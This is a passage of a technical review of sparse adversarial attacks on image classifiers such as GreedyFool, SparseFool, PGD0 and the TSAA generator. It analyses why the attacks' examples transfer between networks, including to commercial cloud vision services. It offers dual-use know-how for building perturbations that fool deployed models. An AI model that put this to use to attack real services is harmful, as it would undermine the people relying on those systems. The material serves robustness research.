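The first row is the comparison just described, and the two rates are identical. The rates for ResNet-50 at κ = 2 and VGG-16 at κ = 4 are also identical when DenseNet-161 is the target. The exact ties are partly luck, since with about 300 photographs each difference has a standard error of roughly three to four points.

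The wider margin does better in six of the ten pairs, equally well in three and worse in one, with an average advantage of 2.3 points. The margin may not be the cause, because the advantage doesn't grow with the difference in margin. It averages 4.1 points where the margins differ by one, 0.9 where they differ by two, and −0.2 where they differ by three. Most of the advantage comes from the four pairs with VGG-16 as the target, so ResNet-50 may simply be a better source than DenseNet-161 for attacking VGG-16.

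The margin may still matter despite the ties, because the source changes along with the margin. VGG-16's gradients may align less well with those of the targets, and the wider margin may make up for it. The logit scales may also differ, in which case a margin of 3 on VGG-16 could be a smaller push than it looks. The medians can also differ when the means are equal. In the first row, the median is 32 pixels for DenseNet-161 and 38 for VGG-16, which should favour the wider margin if extra pixels help.

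### More pixels without more transfer

Comparing two attacks on the same source model avoids the problem of logit scale. Dong and colleagues also ran SparseFool on all three source models. Neither SparseFool nor GreedyFool at κ = 0 aims for a margin.

| Source | Target | SparseFool, mean pixels | GreedyFool (κ = 0), mean pixels | SparseFool, transfer (%) | GreedyFool (κ = 0), transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
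| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 | 187.39 | 47.79 | 15.67 | 17.00 |
| DenseNet-161 | VGG-16 | 187.39 | 47.79 | 26.00 | 23.33 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | 151.52 | 36.41 | 9.67 | 9.67 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 151.52 | 36.41 | 21.33 | 21.00 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | 139.92 | 24.42 | 7.67 | 7.00 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 139.92 | 24.42 | 10.00 | 9.00 |

SparseFool changes four to six times as many pixels as GreedyFool without a margin, yet their transfer rates differ by at most three percentage points in every row. Adding a margin makes much more difference. With κ = 6, GreedyFool changes 127 pixels on DenseNet-161, far fewer than SparseFool. Its examples fool ResNet-50 on 32.33% of photographs, compared with 15.67% for SparseFool. For the other five pairs, SparseFool changes 1.4 to 1.8 times as many pixels as GreedyFool at κ = 6 and transfers about half as often or less.

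This is the best evidence that the number of pixels is not what makes the examples transfer. It also fits the linear account of transfer, because SparseFool and default GreedyFool lower the source's gap by about the same amount. SparseFool changes more pixels to do so, and the extra ones seem to affect the target as little as they affect the source.

However, in the default runs by He and colleagues, SparseFool changed more pixels than GreedyFool and transferred far more often, which would fit an explanation based on pixel count. Until someone finds out why the two groups' GreedyFool results differ, the evidence against pixel count is limited to one study of about 300 photographs.

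### PGD0 has no κ

PGD0 allows a different comparison because it has a fixed pixel budget and no κ. He and colleagues set the budget so that PGD0 changed about as many pixels as wide-margin GreedyFool.

| ε | Source | Attack | Density (%) | White-box rate (%) | Transfer to the other source model (%) | Transfer to VGG-16 (%) | Transfer to DenseNet-161 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | Inception-v3 | PGD0 | 0.56 | 56.50 | 21.95 | 23.60 | 9.69 |
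| 255 | Inception-v3 | GreedyFool, κ = 15 | 0.67 | 100 | 15.09 | 26.37 | 11.94 |
| 255 | ResNet-50 | PGD0 | 0.60 | 75.74 | 20.54 | 43.50 | 16.72 |
| 255 | ResNet-50 | GreedyFool, κ = 15 | 0.75 | 100 | 29.12 | 43.88 | 30.09 |
| 10 | Inception-v3 | PGD0 | 14.54 | 97.89 | 9.70 | 12.73 | 8.16 |
| 10 | Inception-v3 | GreedyFool, κ = 40 | 18.19 | 100 | 10.67 | 11.24 | 6.67 |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | PGD0 | 9.96 | 99.54 | 11.38 | 21.42 | 20.74 |
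| 10 | ResNet-50 | GreedyFool, κ = 30 | 12.64 | 100 | 12.35 | 17.09 | 20.89 |

PGD0 transfers better in four of the twelve comparisons and GreedyFool in eight, but nine of the differences are under five points. PGD0 also changes 16% to 21% fewer pixels. GreedyFool is clearly better in two comparisons, both with ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 255. In that setting, it fools DenseNet-161 almost twice as often as PGD0 and more than twice as often as SparseFool with a raised overshoot factor.

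PGD0 may still build a margin, as it did in the six-pixel image. It raises the cross-entropy, which with only two classes is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−gap))

At a logit gap of 2.5 the loss is 0.08, at −0.8 it is 1.17, and at −6 it is 6.002. Once the label has flipped, the loss grows almost one for one with the margin, so an attack that keeps raising the loss also widens the margin.

This could well explain the results at ε = 10, where PGD0 fools its source on nearly every image. It explains the results at ε = 255 less well. On Inception-v3, PGD0 failed to fool the source on 43.5% of photographs, so those examples had no margin. Yet PGD0's examples, including these failures, fooled ResNet-50 more often than GreedyFool's, all of which had a margin of 15. Even if each rate came from only 500 photographs, the difference would be almost three times its standard error. He and colleagues don't report the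 final logit gaps, so we can't tell whether the PGD0 examples that transferred were the ones with wide margins.

### Dense attacks

Dense attacks change nearly every pixel whatever the margin, so a wider margin can't add many pixels, but it can make each change larger. In 2018, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that a wider margin slightly improved transfer for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but with more distortion. The study's total included examples that failed on the source model, so it may understate the benefit for examples that reached the margin.

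The same study tested EAD-L1, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that adds the l1 norm to the quantity it minimises. A larger κ also made EAD-L1's examples transfer better, but they still transferred far less well than those from the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), a standard dense attack that has no κ. I-FGSM's examples transferred better with a larger amplitude limit and with fewer iterations.

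#### Which gap predicts transfer?

Mao and colleagues examined the margin directly in 2022, on image services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Alibaba and Baidu. They took 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes and applied nine dense attacks, using many versions of ResNet, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 that they had trained themselves as source models. The 180 combinations of attack and source model produced 36,000 adversarial examples. The services return several labels with confidence scores, often using different names from ImageNet's, so the researchers listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label scored above 50% on Google and Amazon, or above 10% on Alibaba and Baidu.

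For each example, they measured the gap between the wrong class the source model chose and its second most likely class, in both logits and softmax probabilities. For each measure, they sorted the examples into five bins and divided each bin's share of the successful examples by its share of all examples. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the success rate within the bin.

The success rate rose almost linearly with the softmax gap on all four services, but it rose clearly with the logit gap only on Baidu's. In linear regressions, the softmax gap had a significant effect (p = 0.002) and the logit gap did not (p = 0.303). The regression with the softmax gap also explained more of the variation, with an adjusted R² of 0.821 compared with 0.653.

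Mao and colleagues then raised κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack, using four source models, and submitted the resulting examples to Amazon and Baidu. Transfer did not always improve. On one source model, the attack lost about a quarter of the examples when κ rose from 60 to 200, because it ran out of iterations before reaching the margin, and transfer to Amazon did not improve. They conclude that the logit gap is neither a good measure of transferability nor a good way to increase it.

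Part of this follows from how softmax works. If two classes share all the probability and their logits differ by g, then

softmax gap = (e^g − 1)/(e^g + 1)

The softmax gap is 0.46 at g = 1, 0.91 at g = 3 and 0.995 at g = 6. It can barely increase after that, and the change between 60 and 200 is negligible. If transfer follows the softmax gap, the first few units of κ should help and later ones should not. That would reconcile the regression with the failure of very large margins.

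The GreedyFool sweep provides a check because it covers the range where the softmax gap levels off. In the two-class case, nine tenths of the softmax gap's rise comes before κ = 3. But with DenseNet-161 as the source, transfer grew as much from κ = 3 to κ = 6 as from 0 to 3. The softmax gap alone can't easily explain that, although it would level off later if other classes held some of the probability. The later gains may come from the extra pixels or from the continuing fall in the logit gap.

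There are two reasons to interpret the regression cautiously. It pools examples from many source models, whose logits may have different scales, so the logit gap could predict transfer poorly across sources but well within a single source. Mao and colleagues also describe their regression results as correlations. They deliberately raised the logit gap but did not do the same with the softmax gap.

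#### Size without gradients

Mao and colleagues also found that, across the nine attacks, the success rate correlated above 0.8 with the Euclidean size of the perturbation, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any one colour value. To test whether size itself causes transfer, they shifted every colour value up or down at random by a tenth of the scale. They redrew this noise until it fooled the source model, or gave up after 1,000 attempts. The table compares the noise with the average over the nine attacks on their ResNet sources.

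| Service | Random noise (%) | Average attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1 | 23.2 |
| Baidu | 36.7 | 19.3 |
| Alibaba | 25.4 | 6.4 |
| Amazon | 16.5 | 7.1 |

The noise did better on every service, although it used no gradients and did not aim for a margin. This supports the extra pixels as the explanation, since changing more pixels by the same amount also increases the perturbation's Euclidean size. But the noise was far larger than any sparse perturbation discussed here. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, its Euclidean size on a 512×512 image is about 89. GreedyFool changes about 600 pixels on Inception-v3 at κ = 15, so its perturbation could reach a size of at most about 42, and only if every colour value in those pixels changed by 1.

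### Can an attack be both sparser and more transferable?

If extra pixels were necessary for transfer, no attack could use fewer pixels and transfer better. A group mainly at the University of Delaware claims to have built one. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, start from a dense perturbation and discard most of it:

1. They run I-FGSM for ten steps with an amplitude limit of 4, which changes nearly every colour value.
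2. They give each colour value a weight and optimise the weights for 200 iterations on ImageNet. The loss combines the cross-entropy for the wrong label with a penalty of 0.001 for every value still in use.
3. Counting the values in use has no helpful gradient, so they approximate it with a narrow bell-shaped curve.
4. They discard every value whose weight is below a threshold and enlarge the remaining changes. A value may now move by up to its distance from the nearer end of the scale, so a mid-grey value can change by about 127 levels instead of 4.

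The loss can produce a margin even though it contains no κ. Suppose there are two classes and each changed colour value adds 0.1 to the margin. At a margin m, changing one more value lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.1/(1 + e^m). This exceeds the penalty of 0.001 until m reaches about 4.6, so a perfect optimiser would keep changing values well past the decision boundary. The real optimiser uses approximations, so it may stop at a different margin.

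On VGG-16, Lin and colleagues fooled the network on every image with an average of 57 changes, compared with 234 for SparseFool. They call these changes pixels, but give 57 as 0.04% of the image, which is right only if they are counting colour values, three per pixel. The changes therefore affect between 19 and 57 pixels. Their table of average counts omits GreedyFool, which needed 24 pixels on the same network in Dong and colleagues' tests, so it isn't clear that the new attack is sparser.

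The transfer rates are remarkable. Examples built on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 99.1% of images, ResNet-101 on 63.3% and ResNet-152 on 55.1%. With ResNet-101 as the source, they compare with other attacks as follows:

| Attack | White-box rate (%) | VGG-16 (%) | VGG-19 (%) | ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' attack | 99.9 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack | 91.2 | 82.6 | 81.9 | 50.5 |
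| Sparse-RS | 89.4 | 85.2 | 76.8 | 65.6 |
| FMN (a minimum-distance attack) | 60.1 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 41.6 |
| GreedyFool | 9.4 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |

Nearly all of these numbers are hard to reconcile with earlier work. In 2018, SparseFool's examples transferred from ResNet-101 to VGG-16 only 25.3% of the time, but here three older attacks exceed 80%. FMN fools both VGG networks far more often than the network it attacked, which suggests that much of its effect depends little on the source. GreedyFool fails on more than 90% of images against its own source, although two other groups found a 100% success rate. Something about the settings probably raised most of the rates and made GreedyFool fail.

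Lin and colleagues don't report pixel counts alongside the transfer rates, and the average of 57 comes from a different source model. They don't report the final logit gaps either, so we can't tell from the results whether the margin or the extra pixels makes the examples transfer. The results would be important if another group reproduced them and reported both measurements, because they would show that changing a few dozen well-chosen pixels is enough for an example to transfer.

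### An experiment that would separate the causes

The direct test is to fix the number of pixels and vary the margin on one source model. sPGD already has a pixel budget, so a researcher could replace its cross-entropy with the loss containing κ and stop each run only when the gap reaches −κ. Runs with a budget of 127 pixels and κ = 0, 2, 4 and 6 would then differ in margin but not in pixel count.

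With the number of pixels fixed, a wider confidence margin κ can come only from larger colour changes or better-chosen pixels. If transfer rose with κ, the cause might be the Euclidean size of the perturbation rather than the margin, so the researcher would need to record that size for every example.

Padding the κ = 0 examples avoids much of this difficulty. On DenseNet-161, GreedyFool changes about 48 pixels per image at κ = 0 and 127 at κ = 6. A researcher could change 79 more pixels at random in each κ = 0 example, with colour changes as large as those in the κ = 6 version, and redraw any that move the source model's gap far from zero. Both sets would then have about the same number of changed pixels and similar Euclidean sizes, but only the κ = 6 set would have a margin.

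In Dong and colleagues' sweep, the two unpadded versions fooled ResNet-50 on 17% and 32% of photographs. If the padded examples reached about 32%, the extra pixels would explain the gain. If they stayed near 17%, the gain would instead come from the margin and the choice of pixels that produced it. The researcher would need roughly 1,300 photographs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the 5% significance level, assuming each version used different photographs. Using the same photographs for both would probably require fewer.

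## Which architectures fool which?

Song and Jung made the most recent broad comparison of per-image attacks. They built examples on ResNet-50 from 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, with the amplitude limit ε set to 10, and tried them on five convolutional networks and five vision transformers. The convolutional targets included Wide ResNet-50, which has the same layers as ResNet-50 but more filters, and EfficientNet-B6, from a family whose designers enlarged depth, width and image size together. The transformers included Swin and Twins, which restrict much of their attention to nearby patches, and TNT, which further divides each patch into smaller ones.

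PGD0 and both variants of sPGD changed 10% of the pixels, while GreedyFool changed 12.7% and SparseFool 12.9%. Every attack fooled ResNet-50 on at least 99.95% of photographs. The table gives the transfer rates, as percentages of the photographs that each target labelled correctly before the attack.

| Target | PGD0 | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | SparseFool (λ = 20) | GreedyFool (κ = 30) |
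|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 | 29.27 | 22.59 | 32.99 | 18.24 | 24.40 |
| DenseNet-161 | 23.54 | 18.35 | 26.08 | 15.53 | 19.83 |
| VGG-16 | 20.94 | 16.25 | 21.98 | 15.83 | 14.95 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 10.09 | 8.16 | 10.39 | 9.74 | 9.80 |
| Inception-v3 | 10.09 | 6.93 | 9.93 | 9.04 | 9.01 |
| **Convolutional mean** | 18.78 | 14.46 | 20.27 | 13.67 | 15.60 |
| TNT-Small | 7.97 | 6.45 | 7.76 | 5.54 | 6.19 |
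| Twins-Small | 7.83 | 5.99 | 8.13 | 4.82 | 6.69 |
| Swin-Tiny | 7.34 | 6.45 | 7.57 | 4.07 | 6.20 |
| ViT-Small | 6.73 | 5.69 | 6.49 | 5.77 | 6.73 |
| DeiT-Small | 4.37 | 3.67 | 4.69 | 2.72 | 3.74 |
| **Transformer mean** | 6.85 | 5.65 | 6.93 | 4.58 | 5.91 |

How often an attack succeeds depends more on the target than on the attack. Each attack fools Wide ResNet-50 six to seven times as often as DeiT-Small, whereas on any one target the best attack succeeds less than twice as often as the worst. On average, the attacks fool the convolutional networks 2.6 to 3.0 times as often as the transformers. But the convolutional networks vary widely, and the fooling rates for EfficientNet-B6 and Inception-v3 are closer to those for the transformers than to the rate for Wide ResNet-50.

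Despite its wide margin, GreedyFool averages 10.8% over all ten targets, compared with 12.8% for PGD0 and 13.6% for unprojected sPGD, which both change fewer pixels. When Song and Jung let those two attacks change 12% of the pixels, the averages rose only to 13.7% and 14.8%, so about 1,000 more pixels per image added roughly one percentage point. Unprojected sPGD does best even though it normally stops at the first wrong label. It may still end up with a margin, because it changes about 5,000 pixels from its first iteration and can overshoot the boundary before it checks the label. Song and Jung don't report the final logit gaps.

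### Do examples transfer better between similar networks?

The three most easily fooled targets are roughly in order of their similarity to the source, ResNet-50. Wide ResNet-50 is a close relative, DenseNet-161 extends ResNet's use of shortcuts between layers, and VGG-16 has no shortcuts. But the order could also arise because some targets are easier to fool whatever the source, and a test with one source is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

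He and colleagues used two sources, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, so we can roughly check whether only the fragility of the targets matters. If so, DenseNet-161's transfer rate should be the same fraction of VGG-16's for either source. The table gives that fraction for PGD0 and for the tuned versions of SparseFool and GreedyFool.

| ε | Attack | Built on Inception-v3 | Built on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
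| 10 | PGD0 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 10 | SparseFool | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 10 | GreedyFool | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| 255 | PGD0 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 255 | SparseFool | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 255 | GreedyFool | 0.45 | 0.69 |

In five of the six rows, DenseNet-161 does relatively worse against examples from ResNet-50, which is expected if the two networks have more in common. The exception is PGD0 at ε = 255, which often failed to fool its own source network. At ε = 255, VGG-16 is much easier to fool than DenseNet-161 whichever source the attacker uses, probably because bright dots disturb it more. The effect of similarity to the source is clearer when the changes are faint.

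Dense attacks show the same effect far more strongly. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* tests transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. With I-FGSM, transfer was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths and within the VGG and DenseNet families, but often much worse to other designs. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use this to work out which family an unknown network belongs to. That would be harder with sparse examples, since two thirds of those built on ResNet-50 fail to fool even Wide ResNet-50.

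### From larger networks to smaller ones?

Modas and colleagues found that sparse examples transfer better from larger networks to smaller ones, and Dong and colleagues drew the same conclusion two years later. Neither group defines "larger", but it can't mean having more parameters, because examples transfer easily from DenseNet-161 to VGG-16, which has almost five times as many. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* lists 29 million parameters for DenseNet-161 and 138 million for VGG-16.

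The claim fits the results better if "larger" means deeper. Both groups tested VGG-16, DenseNet-161 and a ResNet, and in every pair the examples transferred more often from the network with more layers to the one with fewer than in the reverse direction. In Dong and colleagues' tests, this was true for SparseFool and for GreedyFool at every margin. But the deeper networks are also more accurate, so three networks aren't enough to show which property matters, or whether either does.

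There are at least three possible causes:

- The target may be fragile, so that almost any disturbance changes its label.
- The source may be hard to fool, so that the attack has to push the image further before it stops.
- The two networks may rely on the same features.

When adversarial examples transfer better from one network to another than in reverse, the difference has to come mainly from how far the attack must move the image and how easily the target is fooled. Shared features explain the difference poorly. In the linear account of transfer, they appear as the angle between the two networks' gradients, which is the same whichever network is the source, so a small angle should help transfer both ways.

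The third network in each study lets us measure these two factors separately. Modas and colleagues' DenseNet-161 examples fooled ResNet-101 on 17.5% of photographs, compared with 10.8% for their VGG-16 examples, so DenseNet-161 is 1.6 times as good a source. Their ResNet-101 examples fooled VGG-16 on 25.3% and DenseNet-161 on 12.1%, so VGG-16 is 2.1 times as easy a target. If only these two factors matter, examples should transfer from DenseNet-161 to VGG-16 about 1.6 × 2.1 = 3.4 times as often as in the opposite direction. The actual rates were 28.2% and 8.2%, also a ratio of 3.4.

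The same calculation works for Dong and colleagues' results, with ResNet-50 as the third network:

| Study and attack | DenseNet-161 against VGG-16 as a source | VGG-16 against DenseNet-161 as a target | Predicted ratio of the two directions | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues, SparseFool | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Dong and colleagues, SparseFool | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
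| Dong and colleagues, GreedyFool, κ = 0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Dong and colleagues, GreedyFool, κ = 6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The predictions for GreedyFool are somewhat too high, but the differences are within sampling error for about 300 photographs. There is no sign that adversarial examples transfer especially well from large networks to small ones. DenseNet-161 is also a good source when the target is a ResNet, and VGG-16 is also an easy target when the source is a ResNet.

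In Modas and colleagues' random-pixel control, scaled for pixel count, VGG-16 is also about twice as easy to disturb as DenseNet-161, close to the factor of 2.1 in the table. DenseNet-161's advantage as a source also matches the 1.6 ratio between the numbers of pixels that SparseFool had to change on the two networks. The pixel count probably reflects how hard the source was to fool and does not itself cause the advantage.

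This calculation shows that shared features aren't needed to explain why one direction is easier, but it can't rule them out. If DenseNet-161 resembles a ResNet more than VGG-16 does, the resemblance raises DenseNet-161's score as a source and lowers VGG-16's score as a target by about the same factor, so the product of the two scores doesn't change.

Song and Jung's results also suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to how easily it is fooled. Wide ResNet-50 has more parameters than the source model, but it is the easiest target. DenseNet-161 has ten times as many layers as VGG-16, and four of the five attacks fool it more often than VGG-16. Song and Jung used only one source model, so their test doesn't compare the two directions of transfer.

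### VGG-16 is a good source for dense attacks but a poor one for sparse attacks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, examples built on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred better than those from any other family under every dense attack in the study. But with sparse attacks at their default settings, examples built on VGG-16 transferred worst of the three sources Dong and colleagues tested. GreedyFool examples from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about half as often as those from DenseNet-161.

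The stopping rule probably accounts for part of this. I-FGSM can change every colour value by as much as the amplitude limit allows, so its perturbation can be as large for an easily fooled source as for a robust one. GreedyFool stops as soon as it fools the source, which takes about half as many pixels on VGG-16 as on DenseNet-161. The resulting perturbation is too weak to fool most other networks.

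That can't be the whole explanation. VGG's advantage also appeared with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with EAD-L1, which both search for small perturbations instead of using up a fixed limit. When GreedyFool changes about the same number of pixels on each source, VGG-16's examples rise to roughly the others' transfer rate but not above it.

The dense comparison suggests that VGG transfers well because it is a plain chain of convolutions, the design from which later networks grew. Its gradients might then contain fewer features specific to VGG. A sparse attack could lose this benefit by picking the few pixels to which VGG-16 is unusually sensitive. Nobody seems to have tested this on ImageNet. One way would be to run PGD0 with the same pixel budget on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and compare how well the three sets of examples transfer to networks from other families.

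The dense study also found that the best source family can change with the attack. An attacker who uses dense results to pick a source for sparse examples may therefore choose a poor one.

### Inception-v3 and the size of the image

Inception-v3 behaves oddly as a target. He and colleagues' examples from ResNet-50 fool it less often than DenseNet-161 when the changes are faint, but as often or more often when they are bright:

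| Attack on ResNet-50 | Inception-v3, ε = 10 (%) | DenseNet-161, ε = 10 (%) | Inception-v3, ε = 255 (%) | DenseNet-161, ε = 255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 11.38 | 20.74 | 20.54 | 16.72 |
| SparseFool, tuned | 11.87 | 14.23 | 27.18 | 13.56 |
| GreedyFool, tuned | 12.35 | 20.89 | 29.12 | 30.09 |

The generator attack from He et al. transferred better than the per-image attacks in nearly every setting, but it lost this lead when its examples went from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. He et al. suggest that image size may be responsible, because Inception-v3 takes larger images than ResNet-50.

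Resizing an image blends neighbouring pixels. With bilinear interpolation, a common method, each new pixel is a weighted average of up to four old ones. When an image grows from 224×224 to 299×299, one changed pixel spreads over about seven, and the strongest of these keeps between 39% and 100% of the change. A dot that differed from its surroundings by 200 levels therefore still differs by at least 78 somewhere. A pattern of ten-level changes is more easily weakened, because neighbouring changes in opposite directions partly cancel. This would explain why ResNet-50's examples transfer relatively well to Inception-v3 at ε = 255 but badly at ε = 10.

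Shrinking the image can weaken the perturbation more. If an example built on Inception-v3 is resized from 299×299 to 224×224 by the same method, without smoothing first, the pixel most affected by a given change may keep as little as 11% of it. Some changes that matter to the source model would then almost disappear before the image reaches the target model.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that resizing images significantly reduced the transfer of dense examples. Instead of resizing, the study cropped images that were too large to their centre and added a white border to those that were too small. Neither He and colleagues nor Song and Jung describe a similar precaution.

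The same problem may affect EfficientNet-B6, which is designed for 528×528 images. The two convolutional networks that best resisted Song and Jung's examples are thus the two that normally take images larger than 224×224, so their low rates may reflect resizing more than architecture. An attacker can avoid resizing by building the examples at the target's input size, since ResNet-50 averages over all positions before its last layer and so accepts larger images. Repeating the test that way would show how much of the resistance remains.

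### Are transformers harder to fool?

Resizing probably doesn't explain the low rates on the transformers, because the standard versions of all five take 224×224 images. Without EfficientNet-B6 and Inception-v3, the gap is wider, and the remaining convolutional networks are fooled 3.3 to 3.9 times as often as the transformers, depending on the attack.

Transformers could be sturdier in general, or they could simply differ from ResNet-50 in what they respond to. Attacking them directly helps to distinguish the two, but the published results conflict. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) includes a sparse white-box attack that could change 256 pixels. It left these shares of photographs correctly labelled:

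| Network | Before the attack (%) | After the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, 224×224 images | 88.70 | 5.98 |
| ViT, 384×384 images | 90.03 | 3.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.38 | 13.95 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.71 | 23.59 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.04 | 1.33 |

Both transformers did worse than the two ordinary ResNets, although the Wide ResNet did worst of all. The larger ViT lost more accuracy than the smaller one, even though 256 pixels cover only a third as much of its image.

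*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion with JSMA, an older attack that ranks pixels by their estimated effect on the output. Plain vision transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks, while hybrids that combine a transformer with convolutional layers could be fooled with fewer and smaller changes. That test used only 100 adversarial examples. Since the two studies used different attacks, it isn't clear whether transformers are generally harder to fool with a few pixels.

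The evidence for a mismatch between convolutional networks and transformers is somewhat stronger. In tests with a dense one-step attack, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that examples built on convolutional networks rarely fooled transformers. Examples built on one ViT transferred well to ViTs of other sizes, so those ViTs did not resist all transferred examples. Song and Jung's low rates fit this pattern, but they used no transformer as a source and ran no random-pixel control, so their test doesn't show how much of the resistance is specific to examples from ResNet-50.

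The targets differ in training as well as architecture. ViT-Small and DeiT-Small have nearly the same design and differ mainly in training, which for DeiT relied heavily on randomly distorted images. The attacks fool ViT-Small 1.4 to 2.1 times as often as DeiT-Small. Some of the gap between ResNet-50's relatives and the transformers may likewise come from newer training methods. Retraining ResNet-50 and a transformer with the same recipe and repeating the attacks would help separate the effects of architecture and training.

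No published work appears to test whether SparseFool, GreedyFool, PGD0 or sPGD examples built on a transformer fool convolutional ImageNet networks. In the tests of dense attacks, examples from ViTs transferred better to other networks than convolutional examples did to ViTs. This is some reason to expect transformers to be useful sources, but the reversal with VGG-16 shows that a good source for dense attacks can be a poor one for sparse attacks.

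*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) describes a single perturbation that can be used on many images and changes at most 5% of the pixels. The perturbation transferred well in tests on ten architectures, and ResNets were especially vulnerable. These results don't show how well per-image attacks transfer, because fitting a perturbation to many images avoids much of the overfitting that limits those attacks.

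In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed about 1% of each image's pixels, in the shape of an X. They crafted these examples using a source model like CLIP, which matches images with text. The examples disrupted the captions and answers of other vision-language models, but the team did not test them on convolutional ImageNet classifiers.

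## Do trained generators transfer better than wide-margin attacks?

In most published tests, trained generators transfer better than wide-margin attacks and change fewer pixels. TSAA ("transferable sparse adversarial attack"), a generator trained by He and colleagues, beat wide-margin GreedyFool in ten of twelve comparisons, by 22 to 60 percentage points. But a generator limits the number of changed pixels only on average over many photographs. When Song and Jung imposed a limit on every photograph, the existing generators did worse than the best per-image attacks.

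### How TSAA works

Unlike a per-image attack, TSAA does its searching once, during training on the whole ImageNet training set, and afterwards turns any photograph into an adversarial example in a single pass:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph, using three convolutional layers that each halve its width and height, followed by six residual blocks like those in ResNet.
2. One decoder expands the result to full size and outputs a change for each colour value, scaled so that none exceeds the amplitude limit ε.
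3. A second decoder outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Scores above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a mask.
4. TSAA multiplies the colour changes by the mask and adds the result to the photograph.

Like sPGD, TSAA separates the choice of colours from the choice of pixels. He and colleagues also tried a single decoder with an l1 penalty on the whole perturbation. This version changed 82.88% of the pixels, because the penalty shrank the changes without making many exactly zero.

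The threshold in step 3 makes training difficult. A slight change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the second decoder learns nothing. Training with the raw scores and applying the threshold only at the end would avoid this, but the generator might then rely on changes that the threshold removes. For example, a pixel with a score of 0.4 and a colour change of 100 levels would shift by 40 levels during training but not at all in the finished adversarial example.

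TSAA solves this with random quantisation. For each pixel in each training step, it applies the threshold with probability 0.5 and otherwise keeps the raw score. The raw scores pass gradients back to the decoder, while the thresholded ones approximate the finished mask's effect during training. Without random quantisation, the white-box rate on Inception-v3 at ε = 255 fell from 61.24% to 19.92%, and transfer to ResNet-50 fell from 63.76% to 29.06%.

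The training loss has three parts:

loss = adversarial loss + λ × (sum of the mask) + λ_q × (distance between scores and mask)

The first part of the loss is GreedyFool's adversarial loss, with the confidence margin κ set to 0. The second part penalizes each changed pixel, and the sparsity weight λ sets the size of the penalty. The third pushes each score towards 0 or 1, so that thresholding the scores at the end changes them as little as possible.

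With κ = 0, the adversarial loss on a photograph is zero once the source model mislabels it. After that, training on that photograph only pushes the generator to change fewer pixels. A per-image attack with this loss would stop at the boundary, but a generator can't stop separately for each photograph because it uses the same weights for all of them. It probably goes well past the boundary on some photographs and never reaches it on others. He et al. don't report the final logit gaps, so the size of any accidental margin is unknown.

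The table gives TSAA's results, with its lead over wide-margin GreedyFool in brackets.

| ε | Source | Density (%) | White-box rate (%) | Transfer to the other source model (%) | Transfer to VGG-16 (%) | Transfer to DenseNet-161 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | Inception-v3 | 0.46 | 61.24 | 63.76 (+48.7) | 85.94 (+59.6) | 46.22 (+34.3) |
| 255 | ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 79.04 | 25.90 (−3.2) | 85.96 (+42.1) | 60.18 (+30.1) |
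| 10 | Inception-v3 | 14.47 | 87.72 | 45.32 (+34.7) | 50.38 (+39.1) | 28.98 (+22.3) |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 10.52 | 72.90 | 9.20 (−3.2) | 39.48 (+22.4) | 51.18 (+30.3) |

TSAA changes 17% to 31% fewer pixels than GreedyFool in these tests. Excluding training, it takes 0.006 seconds per image, or 30 seconds for 5,000 photographs, while GreedyFool would take 88 hours on Inception-v3 with κ = 15. GreedyFool is much better at fooling the source model, which it does on every photograph.

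### Why would a target be easier to fool than the source?

TSAA's examples from Inception-v3 at ε = 255 fool VGG-16 on 85.94% of photographs but Inception-v3 on only 61.24%, so at least 24.7% of the examples fool VGG-16 without fooling Inception-v3. Those examples can't be explained by the attack exploiting a weakness in Inception-v3 that VGG-16 happens to share.

The generator may instead have learned noise that disturbs convolutional networks in general, and VGG-16 more than most. The results at ε = 10 fit this explanation. When pixel values can change by at most ten levels, no target is easier to fool than the source, so the effect seems to need bright dots.

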